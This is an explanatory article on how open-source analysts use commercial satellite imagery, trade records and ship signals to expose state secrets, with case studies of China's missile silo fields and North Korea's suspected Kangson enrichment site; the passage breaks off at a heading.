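# How open-source intelligence and commercial satellite imagery erode state secrecy

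## What open-source analysts can see and how they check it

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) means findings drawn from information that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy, such as satellite images, trade records, building permits, company announcements and social media posts. ODNI's *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, a plan for the American intelligence agencies, defines it as intelligence that comes exclusively from publicly or commercially available information. Governments practiced OSINT long before anyone else. In 1941 the United States founded a service to monitor foreign broadcasts, according to CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*. Since the 1980s, people outside government have been able to do much of the same work, using satellite images of a kind that only the superpowers once had.

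*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) distinguishes open-source information, the raw material, from open-source intelligence, the analyzed product. For example, an analyst might start with a photograph of a building site and produce a reasoned judgment that the building will house a certain type of reactor, which can be wrong even when the photograph is good.

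### Secrets from rivals and secrets from the public

A state can hide something from rival governments, the public, or both. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration controlled the spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which helped it keep the early days of the crisis quiet in the middle of an election campaign, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. The secrecy kept American voters, rather than Moscow, from knowing where the missiles were.

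In 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. American spy satellites soon gave officials in Washington about as good a view as anyone could get from above. *Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident, Detection and Monitoring* reports that the government kept these images to itself and told the press what it knew through announcements, but that television networks had civilian pictures of the site only a day after the government had its own.

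Commercial satellites mostly erode secrecy from the public. Rivals with spy satellites have often looked already, so what an institute announces as a discovery may have been hidden only from the public. Public proof is still valuable. In the Los Angeles Times' 1986 article *Satellites Show a World of Secrets*, James Williams, former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that commercial pictures of the Afghan border in 1979 would have let newspapers refute Moscow's story that it was up to nothing and had come by invitation. Pictures of massed troops would have made the first claim very hard to maintain, though they could not have disproved an invitation. Williams also saw that the same cameras could expose secret American operations.

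### From Chernobyl to daily coverage

The United States launched its first civilian Landsat satellite in 1972. USGS's *Landsat Chernobyl* reports that on 29 April 1986 Landsat 5 became the first civilian satellite to confirm the Chernobyl disaster, three days after an explosion that Soviet officials at first denied. The French satellite SPOT 1, which had reached orbit on 22 February that year according to Airbus' *40 years of geospatial innovation*, took sharper images, with a resolution of 10 meters. ABC News used SPOT imagery of the plant, and PBS's *Spy Photos That Made History* describes this as the first time a news organization independently confirmed a major story with commercial satellite images. Within months American networks had also broadcast SPOT pictures of the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan and the space center at Baikonur.

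A 1992 US law authorized private companies to operate imaging satellites and sell high-quality pictures, as Trajectory's *Celebrating IKONOS* explains. This led to IKONOS, which launched on 24 September 1999 and was the first commercial satellite with a resolution finer than one meter. Its builder, Lockheed Martin (2008), gives its black-and-white resolution as 0.82 meters. ESA's *IKONOS-2 Overview* dates the first sales to 1 January 2000.

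The next advance was in how often satellites photographed the same place. Planet's *Mission 1 Complete!* (2017) announced that the company's 200 satellites now photographed all of Earth's land every day. Most of those satellites capture far less detail than IKONOS did, with a native resolution of 3.7 to 4.0 meters according to ESA's *About PlanetScope and SkySat*. But nobody has to choose the target in advance. Quartz's *A startup's constellation of tiny satellites*, published while the fleet was still growing, explained that bulk collection lets a company monitor the ground, whereas older operators could only point their satellites at chosen targets. An analyst who becomes suspicious of a place can go back through the archive to the week when the digging began.

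### Light, radar and heat

Most images used in open-source work are optical. The sensor records reflected sunlight, and the result looks like a photograph. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky.

Radar satellites can image the ground in darkness and through cloud and rain because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, as Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR* explains. A radar's resolution depends on the length of its antenna. According to NASA's *What is SAR?*, a satellite using a wavelength of about 5 centimeters would need an antenna some 4,250 meters long to resolve 10 meters on the ground. Engineers simulate a long antenna by combining the echoes that a short one collects as the satellite moves, a technique called synthetic aperture radar. Analysts need separate training to read the images because familiar objects look different in them.

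Thermal sensors record emitted heat, so they come closest to showing whether a plant is running. Before the Chernobyl explosion, Landsat's thermal band showed warm water leaving the power station and cooling as it circled a pond. On 29 April the whole pond was at one temperature, so analysts could infer that the plant had stopped. Landsat's pixels are coarse. Sharper commercial thermal imagery is recent, and its supply has been unreliable. HotSat-1, the first satellite to provide it commercially according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, worked from June to December 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that its successor reached orbit on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu, the operator, says in *First light, real insight* (2026) that the new satellite imaged a Cuban refinery two days before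 Havana announced its first products from domestic crude. This suggests that thermal imagery could reveal such activity before a government does, but SatVu published the image on 7 May, after the announcement, so it disclosed nothing that Cuba was still hiding.

### What fits in a pixel

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so an object's width divided by the resolution is the number of pixels across it. In the same image, a structure 70 meters long, roughly the size of the shelters that revealed China's new missile silos in 2021, spans about 23 times as many pixels as a military vehicle 3 meters wide.

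| Resolution | Pixels across the 70 m structure | Pixels across the 3 m vehicle | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7 | 0.3 | A large building or clearing as a coarse block; no vehicles |
| 3 m | 23 | 1 | The building's outline and the roads around it; a vehicle as a speck at best |
| 0.3 m | 233 | 10 | Roof fittings and doors; the vehicle's type, perhaps its model |

The last column follows from rules of thumb. In the 1950s John Johnson measured how fine a pattern of bars an observer must be able to resolve through a sensor to detect, recognize or identify military vehicles through it. Lombardo explains in *Target Acquisition Paper* that Johnson's unit, the cycle, is one black bar and one white bar, so one cycle needs about two pixels. In the modified criteria that Leachtenauer reproduces, detecting a vehicle takes about 1 cycle, or 2 pixels, across its narrowest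 dimension. Recognizing its type (tank, troop carrier, truck) takes 4 cycles, or 8 pixels, and identifying the model takes 6.4 cycles, or about 13 pixels. Ten pixels across the vehicle at 0.3 meters are therefore enough to recognize the type but slightly too few to identify the model.

A second version of the criteria uses the geometric mean of length and width, with thresholds of 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. A vehicle 3 meters wide and 7 meters long has a geometric mean of about 4.6 meters. At 0.3-meter resolution it spans 7.6 cycles, enough to identify its model. At 3 meters it spans 0.76, barely enough to detect it. Pike (1997) gives similar limits in *Resolution Comparison*. Analysts can detect vehicles but not recognize them in 2.5-meter images, and 10-meter images are barely adequate for detecting larger buildings. Pike calls 50-centimeter resolution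 marginal for identifying vehicles and 25-centimeter resolution sufficient.

These are rough guides. Bright objects can show up even when they should be too small to see, which is how Landsat 5 could register burning graphite inside a wrecked reactor. Haze or a poor angle can spoil an image even when its pixels are small enough. American agencies adopted a scale based on tasks because resolution is an imperfect predictor of what people can read from an image, according to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997). The Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* lists the tasks for each level from 0 to 9. For optical images, an analyst can detect an open missile silo door at level 4, tell a sedan from a station wagon at level 6 and read a truck's registration number at level 9. IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) matches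 levels 4, 6 and 9 to ground resolutions of 1.2 to 2.5 meters, 0.40 to 0.75 meters and under 10 centimeters, respectively.

Analysts can also use this arithmetic to check exaggerated claims about satellite imagery. In 1986 another former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said after a demonstration of SPOT's enhanced imagery that he had seen a small girl's facial expressions. A face would fill less than a thousandth of one SPOT pixel, so SPOT could not have photographed her expressions from orbit.

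Revisit time is the wait before a satellite or fleet photographs the same place again. When the subject moves, it matters as much as sharpness. IKONOS repeated its ground track within 14 days and crossed the equator at 10:30 a.m. local time. Anyone with something to hide could plan around that schedule. The European Sentinel-2 satellites return every five days and provide free 10-meter images. Planet's fleet passes daily, and its small group of sharper satellites can collect sub-meter images of a chosen spot several times a day.

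### From a hint to a finding

Krawec uses China's CFR-600, a pair of fast breeder reactors on the coast of Fujian province, as a worked example to teach the routine. Fast breeders produce more plutonium than they consume, and plutonium can be used in nuclear weapons.

Open-source analysis begins with a hint about where to look, such as a news report, a company announcement or a change in a cheap image. Analysts use a method called "tipping and cueing", mostly to save money. Free, low-resolution pictures show that somebody is moving earth (the tip), and the analyst then buys or orders a sharp picture of that spot alone (the cue).

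Before examining images closely, an analyst works out which signatures to look for. A signature is a visible feature or pattern that distinguishes one kind of facility from others, and it results from the facility's engineering. A sodium-cooled reactor, for example, needs argon to blanket the liquid sodium, which reacts violently with air and water. Krawec expected the plant to have a domed containment building 40 to 50 meters long, a tall ventilation stack, argon equipment, and channels for the seawater that condenses the turbine's steam. Images from December 2022 showed a dome, identifiable by its curved shadow, and four thin metal-capped towers that "could be" for argon. Many industrial sites have a stack or a few towers, but the combination of features suggests a sodium-cooled reactor.

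Analysts next compare dated images. One from 30 September 2022 shows the outline of the reactor vessel before the building had a roof, so the identification no longer depends on the roof's shape. The same method can test official claims. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna said the steel structures of its data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from 3 April in which the foundations were still unfinished. The 18 days between the image and the statement leave a little room for doubt, but an image from late August still showed bare foundation at the eastern end. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

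Photographs taken on the ground show details that satellite images can't, but they are useful only if the analyst can establish where they were taken. Analysts geolocate a photograph by matching fixed features, such as a bend in a road, the spacing of chimneys or a ridge on the horizon, to the overhead image. Krawec compared the second reactor's footprint in a construction photograph with the satellite view. If several unrelated details match, the photograph is unlikely to show a different place, though its date needs a separate check.

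Analysts then look for a second source that does not depend on the first. Two analysts who study the same image do not count as independent sources. A good second source for the CFR-600 is Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, which announced in December 2022 that it had delivered the initial fuel, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute. As the supplier, Rosatom could rely on its own records rather than satellite images.

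Last, the analyst says how sure the finding is, in words such as "possible", "probable" or "likely". In 2023 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation saw what appeared to be steam above the CFR-600 reactor building and thought it "highly possible" that the reactor had already started. A later article from the same institute gave the conclusion as "ready to start operation", a weaker claim. Krawec thinks visible plumes are unlikely at a sodium-cooled plant and warns that their absence would prove nothing. She infers, mainly from water flowing out of the site in May 2025, that at least one reactor is running. That seems plausible to me but weakly supported, since flowing water shows only that pumps are working. A thermal image of the outflow would be a better test.

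People also tend to drop hedges when they pass findings on. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, judges from periodic steam since January 2026 that a plant in Gansu province for extracting plutonium from spent fuel has "likely" begun operating, but the article's headline omits "likely".

### Trade records and ship signals

Images show where something is, but seldom who supplied it. Customs records can help because many name the sender, the recipient, the declared goods and their value, although sellers sometimes disguise shipments. To track ships, analysts can use the radio signals that large merchant vessels on international voyages must broadcast to avoid collisions. These signals give a ship's identity, position and course, and companies collect and sell them. A crew can switch off the transmitter or send a false position, but analysts can then look for the ship in radar images.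 A gap in the signal at a convenient moment is also a hint that the crew is hiding something.

### Who does the work, and who pays

Open-source analysts work in policy institutes, universities and newsrooms, and some are volunteers who pool their findings online. Some have government experience. Krawec worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Department of Defense before founding a consultancy, and a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, helped pay for her guide. Satellite companies sometimes share images with researchers. Amnesty International was one of Planet's early users and tracked refugee camps in Syria.

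Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent high-resolution image typically costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At the lowest price, imaging 1,000 square kilometers of desert once would cost about $15,000, and detecting change requires imaging it at least twice. Landsat images, Sentinel-2 images and Google Earth's archive are free, but analysts cannot choose the date of the images. Analysts also depend on a few sellers, who can withhold images, as companies did during the 2026 Iran war.

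### What stays hidden

Optical satellites cannot see through roofs. Images taken during construction sometimes show the interior, as they did at the CFR-600, but only if a satellite passed over while the building was open, and they cannot show what the owner later moved in or out. Tunnels are harder to assess because an analyst can see only the entrance and the heap of excavated rock, and must guess at the rest. In some regions, cloud can hide a site for weeks. Radar can see through it, but fewer people can interpret radar images.

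Small mobile objects are hard to track for a different reason. A missile truck can leave between two satellite passes or park in a shed. Daily images might catch its departure, but they are too coarse to show it as more than a speck. The sharper images that would identify it cover little ground, and someone has to choose where to point the satellite.

Satellite images, however sharp, cannot show what a government intends. In August 1986 three American networks used SPOT images of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to report that Moscow was preparing to end its year-long pause in nuclear testing. Two weeks later Mikhail Gorbachev extended the pause, and Soviet tests resumed only in February 1987. The preparations may well have been real, since a government can get ready for a test and then put it off, and the images would look the same either way.

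## China's missile silo fields, found in 2021

In the summer of 2021, analysts using commercial and free satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. A silo is a vertical shaft, closed by a heavy lid, that holds a missile ready for launch. For decades China had operated about 20 of them, all for the DF-5, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that crews must fill with liquid fuel before launch. The new fields have 320 silos for solid-fueled missiles, which don't need to be fueled before launch.

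### From a training ground to the desert

The search started from a site analysts already knew, a training area near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia. It belongs to the Rocket Force, the branch of the Chinese military that operates land-based missiles, which built some silos of a new type there. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* traces one of them through dated images. Workers began preparing the site in July 2019. By early August they had dug a deep shaft six meters wide inside a shallower pit 14 to 15 meters wide, and in September they put a shelter over the hole. Anyone who had followed this sequence knew what a Chinese silo looks like from above while a shelter still covers it.

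Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, had earlier worked together on a catalog of Rocket Force units. After weeks of searching images of northwestern China, they found more than a hundred Jilantai-style shelters in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. The Washington Post broke the story on 30 June 2021 with a count of 119 sites. *Chinese ICBM Silos*, by Lewis and Eveleth, gives the number as 120.

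Lewis and Eveleth worked from Planet's near-daily 3-meter images. A high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles, so covering the site's roughly 700 square miles would have taken at least 23 of them. They also used Planet's archive to date the construction. They first said it had begun after February 2021, then checked again and found that it went back to March 2020, though most of it was recent.

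Matt Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, found the next field near Hami in eastern Xinjiang, about 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen. Work there was at a much earlier stage. On 26 July, the Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported domes over at least 14 silos and cleared ground for another 19. Its estimate of about 110 silos therefore included more than 70 with neither a dome nor a cleared plot, which Korda and his colleague Hans Kristensen inferred from the outline of the grid. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) supports their inference, counting 110 silos at Hami.

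Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an education and research body of the US Air Force, found a field in Hanggin Banner, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The institute publicized it on 12 August. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) gives the initial count as at least 29 silos, 13 of them under domes. *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*, in The War Zone, reports that Lee used free 10-meter Sentinel-2 images. This qualifies Lewis and Eveleth's claim that nobody could have detected and characterized Yumen without frequent wide-area images of the kind Planet sells. The search required wide coverage but not 3-meter resolution, at least for someone who already knew the pattern.

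| Field | Announced in 2021 | What the images showed then | Silos counted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | 30 June | About 120 construction sites | 120 |
| Hami, Xinjiang | 26 July | 14 domes, 19 cleared plots, a grid for about 110 | 110 |
| Hanggin Banner, Inner Mongolia | 12 August | At least 29 silos, 13 under domes | 90 |

The counts in the last column come from Kristensen and colleagues, who call the Hanggin Banner field "Yulin".

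### Domes, grids and trenches

Most of the shelters were inflatable domes like those put over tennis courts. The common type covers about 4,125 square meters and has one airlock for pedestrians and another for vehicles. Analysts saw identical domes at Jilantai, Yumen and Hami. At Jilantai, the first four silos had solid, garage-like shelters and the later ones had domes. Yumen followed the same order, with 11 solid shelters before the domes.

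The domes hid technical details from satellites and protected the construction work from the weather. Winter temperatures around Jilantai can fall below -25 degrees Celsius, cold enough for fresh concrete to freeze and crack, and sandstorms are common. But the domes also made it easier to discover that there were silos at all. An open pit 15 meters across spans 5 pixels in a Planet image and 1.5 in a Sentinel-2 image, while a 70-meter dome spans 23 and 7. Lee would have had little chance of noticing open pits, but the round domes at Hanggin Banner, about 78 meters across based on their estimated area of 4,725 square meters, were large enough to see in free imagery. Smaller covers might not have been practical, since builders lengthened some of the domes at Yumen by about 20 meters, presumably because they needed more room.

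The Federation of American Scientists acknowledged that identical domes do not prove identical work underneath. But the shelters covered the sites for only part of the construction. Lewis and Eveleth had images of some sites from before the shelters went up, showing circular excavations. By late 2021 workers had taken down more than 40 shelters across the sites, including at least 29 at Yumen. The uncovered sites had what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with small auxiliary buildings and access roads with turns wide enough for long trucks. The radar company Capella Space had also imaged a Yumen dome in July, while it was still up. The image showed the outlines of some structures inside and a good deal of activity at the center, where the shaft should be, but little else was clear.

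The spacing of the silos also helped identify them. Each silo stands about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbors, and at Yumen and Hami they form an almost perfect triangular grid. At that spacing, each silo takes up 3² × √3/2, or about 7.8 square kilometers. The Federation of American Scientists put the area of the Hami site at roughly 800 square kilometers in 2021, enough for about 103 silos, which is close to the estimate of 110. The silos at Hanggin Banner have the same spacing but a more random layout, so a regular grid helps identify a silo field but is not required.

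Crews had dug trenches between the silos, presumably for communications cables. At Yumen, trenches connected each possible underground launch control center to ten silos. If that pattern holds across the field, its 120 silos would need 12 centers. The trenches help rule out innocent explanations because, unlike a dome alone, they show how the sites work together.

Other buildings are harder to identify. Hami and Hanggin Banner each have a complex with three large parallel tubes set in trenches. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that these might be for storing missile components or for a command bunker, but said it had no evidence for either.

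### The wind-farm claim

Some commentators, including in Chinese media, suggested that the sites were wind farms. Wind turbines also stand at regular intervals on flat, empty ground, and in coarse images a turbine base and a silo site can both look like a bright patch at the end of a road. The Federation of American Scientists found one Chinese site with a similar but much more closely spaced pattern. Sharper images of that site showed turbine structures that were much smaller than the domes and looked very different. There is also some evidence that China is putting turbines between the silos at Yumen, and some American silos have turbines close by, so a photograph of a turbine at Yumen would not refute the silo interpretation.

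Little else supports the claim that the sites were wind farms. A turbine foundation has no hatch and does not need a climate-controlled dome with a vehicle airlock. US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, said the sites were silos, not wind farms. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military lists the fields as missile brigades, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

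### What governments said, and what Washington already knew

Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied the silos. The Foreign Ministry did not answer the Washington Post's emails and faxes, and on 30 July 2021 it told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. In December 2025, when journalists asked about a Pentagon claim that China had filled many of the silos, ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not directly comment on the details. According to The Edge Singapore, he accused Washington of creating a pretext to upgrade its own nuclear forces.

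Admiral Charles Richard, the head of America's Strategic Command, welcomed the outside analysis. He told a conference in Alabama on 12 August 2021 that he usually had to pay people to do this work, and suggested that anyone who enjoyed studying commercial images of China "keep looking". The Pentagon published no images of its own. The War Zone found this curious, since officials could have released commercial pictures without exposing any secret capability. It suggested that the Pentagon was content to let outsiders make a case that also supported its expensive plans for new nuclear weapons.

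US intelligence had seen the general trend. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. In its 2020 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said developments in 2019 suggested a move to an "expanded silo-based force". It cited the silos at Jilantai as evidence that China wanted to be able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. In April 2021, two months before the Yumen story, Richard told Congress about a "breathtaking expansion" that included more ICBMs.

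None of these statements mentions Yumen, Hami or Hanggin Banner. The 2020 report's evidence from 2019 could not have included Yumen, where work began in March 2020. Still, American spy satellites are unlikely to have missed 15 months of construction at a site that two researchers found in commercial images, and Richard's invitation to keep looking sounds as if he knew there was more to find. Washington probably knew about at least some of the silos before the public did, but no official has said publicly when it learned of them.

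### Predicting where further fields would go

Jason Faust of Johns Hopkins University tried to find silo fields systematically rather than by luck. Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, measured what the three known fields had in common and then searched a map of China for similar places. The study appeared on Tearline, a website where the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency publishes unclassified work by outside researchers.

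Faust kept only ground that passed four tests:

- It lies within 81 kilometers of a railway, the distance of the most remote known field. The average was 67 kilometers.
- Bedrock is more than 25 meters down. The DF-41, the missile that Faust expected in the silos, is 20 to 22 meters long, and digging through soil is faster than cutting rock.
- The ground slopes by less than 2 degrees. The steepest slope at the known fields was 1.48 degrees.
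- The surface is bare or has only shrubs.

Software then searched for unbroken areas large enough for 40, 60, 80 or 100 silos. For each size, Faust chose the two areas with the deepest bedrock, which gave eight candidate sites, most in western China.

The railway test is the weakest. Faust borrowed the idea from the Soviet Union, which built most of its missile bases within 40 to 65 kilometers of a railway, and conceded that the test excluded much of southwestern China, where the ground is otherwise suitable. Only Hami has a rail transfer facility, according to Kristensen and colleagues, so railways may matter less than Faust supposed. The study also leaves out the fields' distance from American forces, which may have mattered more, since all three lie out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. The bedrock map is itself a prediction, extrapolated from 6,382 observations across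 the country.

A better check would have been to derive the tests from two of the fields and see whether they picked out the third. As it is, the study's eight sites can only be checked against later discoveries. Four years later, Kristensen and colleagues still list just three large fields for solid-fueled missiles. China may have stopped at three, in which case none of the eight sites could have been right, however good the method. The method would still help anyone deciding which deserts to photograph first.

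### Full silos, empty silos and decoys

By the end of 2021, the images were very strong evidence that China was building silos, but they could not show how many would hold missiles. "It could very easily be 12," Lewis said of the 120 silos at Yumen, according to The War Zone's *Is China Reviving America’s Cold War-Era “Shell Game” ICBM Deployment Strategy?*

Lewis had in mind an American plan from the late 1970s. The United States wanted to protect 200 new MX missiles from a Soviet first strike by giving each one 23 shelters and moving it secretly among them. Soviet planners would have had to destroy all 4,600 shelters to be sure of destroying the missiles. In the end the United States put its MX missiles in ordinary silos.

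There were reasons to think that China might do something similar. Silos are easy to find and accurate missiles can destroy them, so it makes little sense to put a small arsenal in fixed silos unless the attacker has to waste warheads on empty ones. Lewis and Eveleth thought Yumen's layout looked much more like the American plan than like earlier Chinese missile bases. John W. Lewis and Hua Di, two historians of China's missile program, wrote in 1992 that the Chinese had studied American schemes of this kind and then protected their DF-5s with fake silos, shallow holes made to look real. Jeffrey Lewis leaned strongly toward the shell-game explanation, while Eveleth was neutral.

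The same facts also fit a plan to fill every silo. China wants enough missiles to survive an American attack and get through American missile defenses. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that worry about the missiles' survival was the main motive, and that Beijing settled the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016, long before anyone exposed the silos. But 320 loaded silos would also serve that purpose. A half-built field, a field waiting for missiles and a field with permanent decoys can look the same in satellite images for years. Some observers wondered whether the silos were for missile-defense interceptors, although they would be poorly placed to stop missiles from the United States.

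In April and May 2024, Kristensen and colleagues saw another set of covers at Yumen. These were camouflage structures over more than 30 silos, and they were too low for crews to load missiles under them. According to reports from early that year, US intelligence had found that corruption in the Rocket Force had led to faulty silo lids. The analysts infer that crews were repairing or replacing those lids under the covers. If so, China wanted the silos to work, and shallow decoys of the old kind now seem unlikely. The repairs do not count against a shell game, however, because that also needs working silos.

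The images did not show which type of missile the silos were for either. Lewis and Eveleth thought the DF-41 likely, mainly because the Pentagon had said for three years that China was considering silos for it. Faust's 25-meter bedrock rule relied on the same guess. The Pentagon now says the silos are for DF-31-class missiles. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ". *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026) says the J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for "well", which the military uses for silos.

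In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists calculated that China's ICBMs carried about 185 warheads. Filling the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami with single-warhead missiles would bring the total to 415, while filling them with DF-41s carrying three warheads each would bring it to 875. Kristensen and colleagues count one warhead for each DF-31-class missile, which would give China's ICBM force about 600 warheads if all three fields were filled. However, a former head of Strategic Command suggested in 2023 that the DF-31A could carry several.

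### How many silos hold missiles now

The Pentagon's 2024 report said that China had loaded at least some of the new silos. The 2025 edition, published that December, said that China had "likely loaded more than 100" across the three fields, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), or almost a third of the 320. At the MX plan's ratio of one missile to 23 shelters, 320 silos would hold only 14 missiles. If the Pentagon is right, any Chinese shell game has more missiles per silo than the MX plan or Lewis's 12 in 120.

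Independent analysts have not been able to confirm the Pentagon's figure. Kristensen and colleagues searched various kinds of images from several companies and saw no widespread loading at any of the fields. This is weak evidence against the figure, because a crew could load a missile between two sharp images, and the government may also have intercepted messages or human sources. But in 2021 a commercial satellite photographed what looked like a crew loading a missile into a silo at Jilantai. More than 100 such operations should be easier to detect than one, so the absence of any clear pattern is at least puzzling.

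Warhead estimates are only partly independent evidence that the silos contain missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's "low 600s", but they say they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces they can see unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Because their estimate partly assumes that China has made warheads for the silos, its agreement with the Pentagon's figure cannot confirm that missiles are in them.

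The Pentagon credits China with 550 ICBM launchers, counting both silos and trucks, but only 400 missiles, so some silos may be empty. Kristensen and colleagues think China may still be producing missiles for the remaining launchers, and they see construction continuing at all three fields. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2026 that China still had about 400 ICBMs but could have 700 by 2035, according to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, a Ukrainian news report. That would be more than enough for every launcher China has today, so if the forecast is right, China will probably fill any empty silos rather than keep them as permanent decoys.

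China is also building around the silos. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) reported more than 80 pads that mobile missile launchers and air-defense batteries could use, along with bunkers and communications sites. Mobile launchers scattered over thousands of square kilometers would present an attacker with some of the same targeting problems as a shell game, but China would not have to leave silos empty.

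Even a silo with a missile in it may not hold a nuclear warhead, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles of any kind in January 2026. Kristensen and colleagues have found tunnels at Yumen and Hami that might be for storing warheads near the silos. Crews began digging the Yumen tunnels in early 2025, and by March 2026 satellite images showed two entrances.

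## North Korea's enrichment plants and missile bases

Analysts could identify China's silos because they had images from before the shelters went up and after they came down. They have no such images of the machines in North Korea's uranium enrichment plants, because crews install the machines after the roof is on. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, have had no access to the country since 2009, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The agency relies on satellite images and open sources, including photographs that North Korea chooses to publish.

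### Why a centrifuge hall is hard to recognize

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 4 percent for reactor fuel or 90 percent for weapons. Plants usually turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in thousands of centrifuges. The centrifuges are linked in groups called cascades, so that each stage enriches the gas a little further.

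A reactor is much easier to watch than an enrichment plant because it has to get rid of heat. In December 2023, IAEA analysts saw steam and melting river ice where cooling water left a new reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, and concluded that the reactor had started up (IAEA, *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2024). Centrifuges give off little heat and fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Analysts might still detect them from air conditioning, maintenance workshops, and deliveries of the heavy cylinders that hold the gas.

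### Finding Kangson

The public search for a second enrichment plant began with a leak. In May 2018 the Washington Post, citing David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, reported that North Korea had a covert plant "believed to be called Kangsong". At the end of June, press reports gave the American intelligence name as Kangson. According to The Diplomat (2018), Kangson is the colonial-era name of Chollima, a steel town near Pyongyang, so Jeffrey Lewis and his team, who later helped find the Yumen silos, examined the large buildings there one by one. They also went through propaganda footage of the country's leaders touring local factories and found that one large building never appeared.

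The building was about 110 meters long and 50 meters wide. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, its roof was bare while snow covered the roofs around it, so something inside was producing heat. Large trucks visited regularly, and an opening on the western side appeared big enough for them to drive in. A one-kilometer wall enclosed the site, including apartment blocks and two monuments of a kind that often commemorates a leader's visit.

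Most of this evidence would fit any important factory. Snow also melts on the roof of a heated workshop, and North Korea walls off many military plants. Lewis acknowledged that his team could not say whether the building was an enrichment plant, only that it was suitable for one and had "no obvious inconsistencies". The stronger evidence came from a US government source, who told The Diplomat that this was the site American intelligence called Kangson. Another source said the United States had noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010, so the roof had evidently hidden the building's purpose from spy satellites too.

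Procurement records gave a separate reason to expect a second plant. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) cites Albright's finding that North Korea's purchases from around 2002 and 2003 could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. The Yongbyon hall that North Korea showed to the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker in 2010 held about 2,000. Analysts could not tell from the purchases whether North Korea had built the others, or where they were.

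### The workshop theory

Some specialists doubted that Kangson was a uranium enrichment plant. *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018), published on 38 North, a website about North Korea, said there was "little tangible evidence" for the claim. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, made the most detailed case against it in *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), also on 38 North. He thought the site was probably a machine shop that made and tested centrifuge parts.

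Heinonen first considered the building, which construction images suggested had a second story with a concrete floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms each, which he considered too heavy for an upper floor. If the centrifuges were on the ground floor, the floor above could fall on them in an earthquake. If the middle of the building was instead one tall hall, it was taller than centrifuges needed but normal for a machine shop.

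He also listed expected features that he could not see. He saw no workshops for maintaining the centrifuges, no facilities for decontaminating broken ones, and no air-conditioning units, although such units were visible at Yongbyon and at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that used the same type of centrifuge. He estimated that a plant of that size would involve 40 to 60 cylinder transfers a year, but governments monitoring the site had told the UN Panel of Experts, which investigated breaches of sanctions on North Korea, that they had seen none.

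The missing cylinders were a better reason than the extra floor to doubt that Kangson was enriching uranium. Commercial satellites could easily miss a delivery that happened about once a week, but governments with their own satellites had more chances to see one. Still, crews could have unloaded cylinders indoors if trucks drove into the building. According to the Oman Observer's *Clandestine North Korea sites could complicate denuclearisation efforts*, even Albright, whose work had prompted the search, still saw "anomalies" that ruled out high confidence that the site was enriching uranium.

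### Photographs from inside

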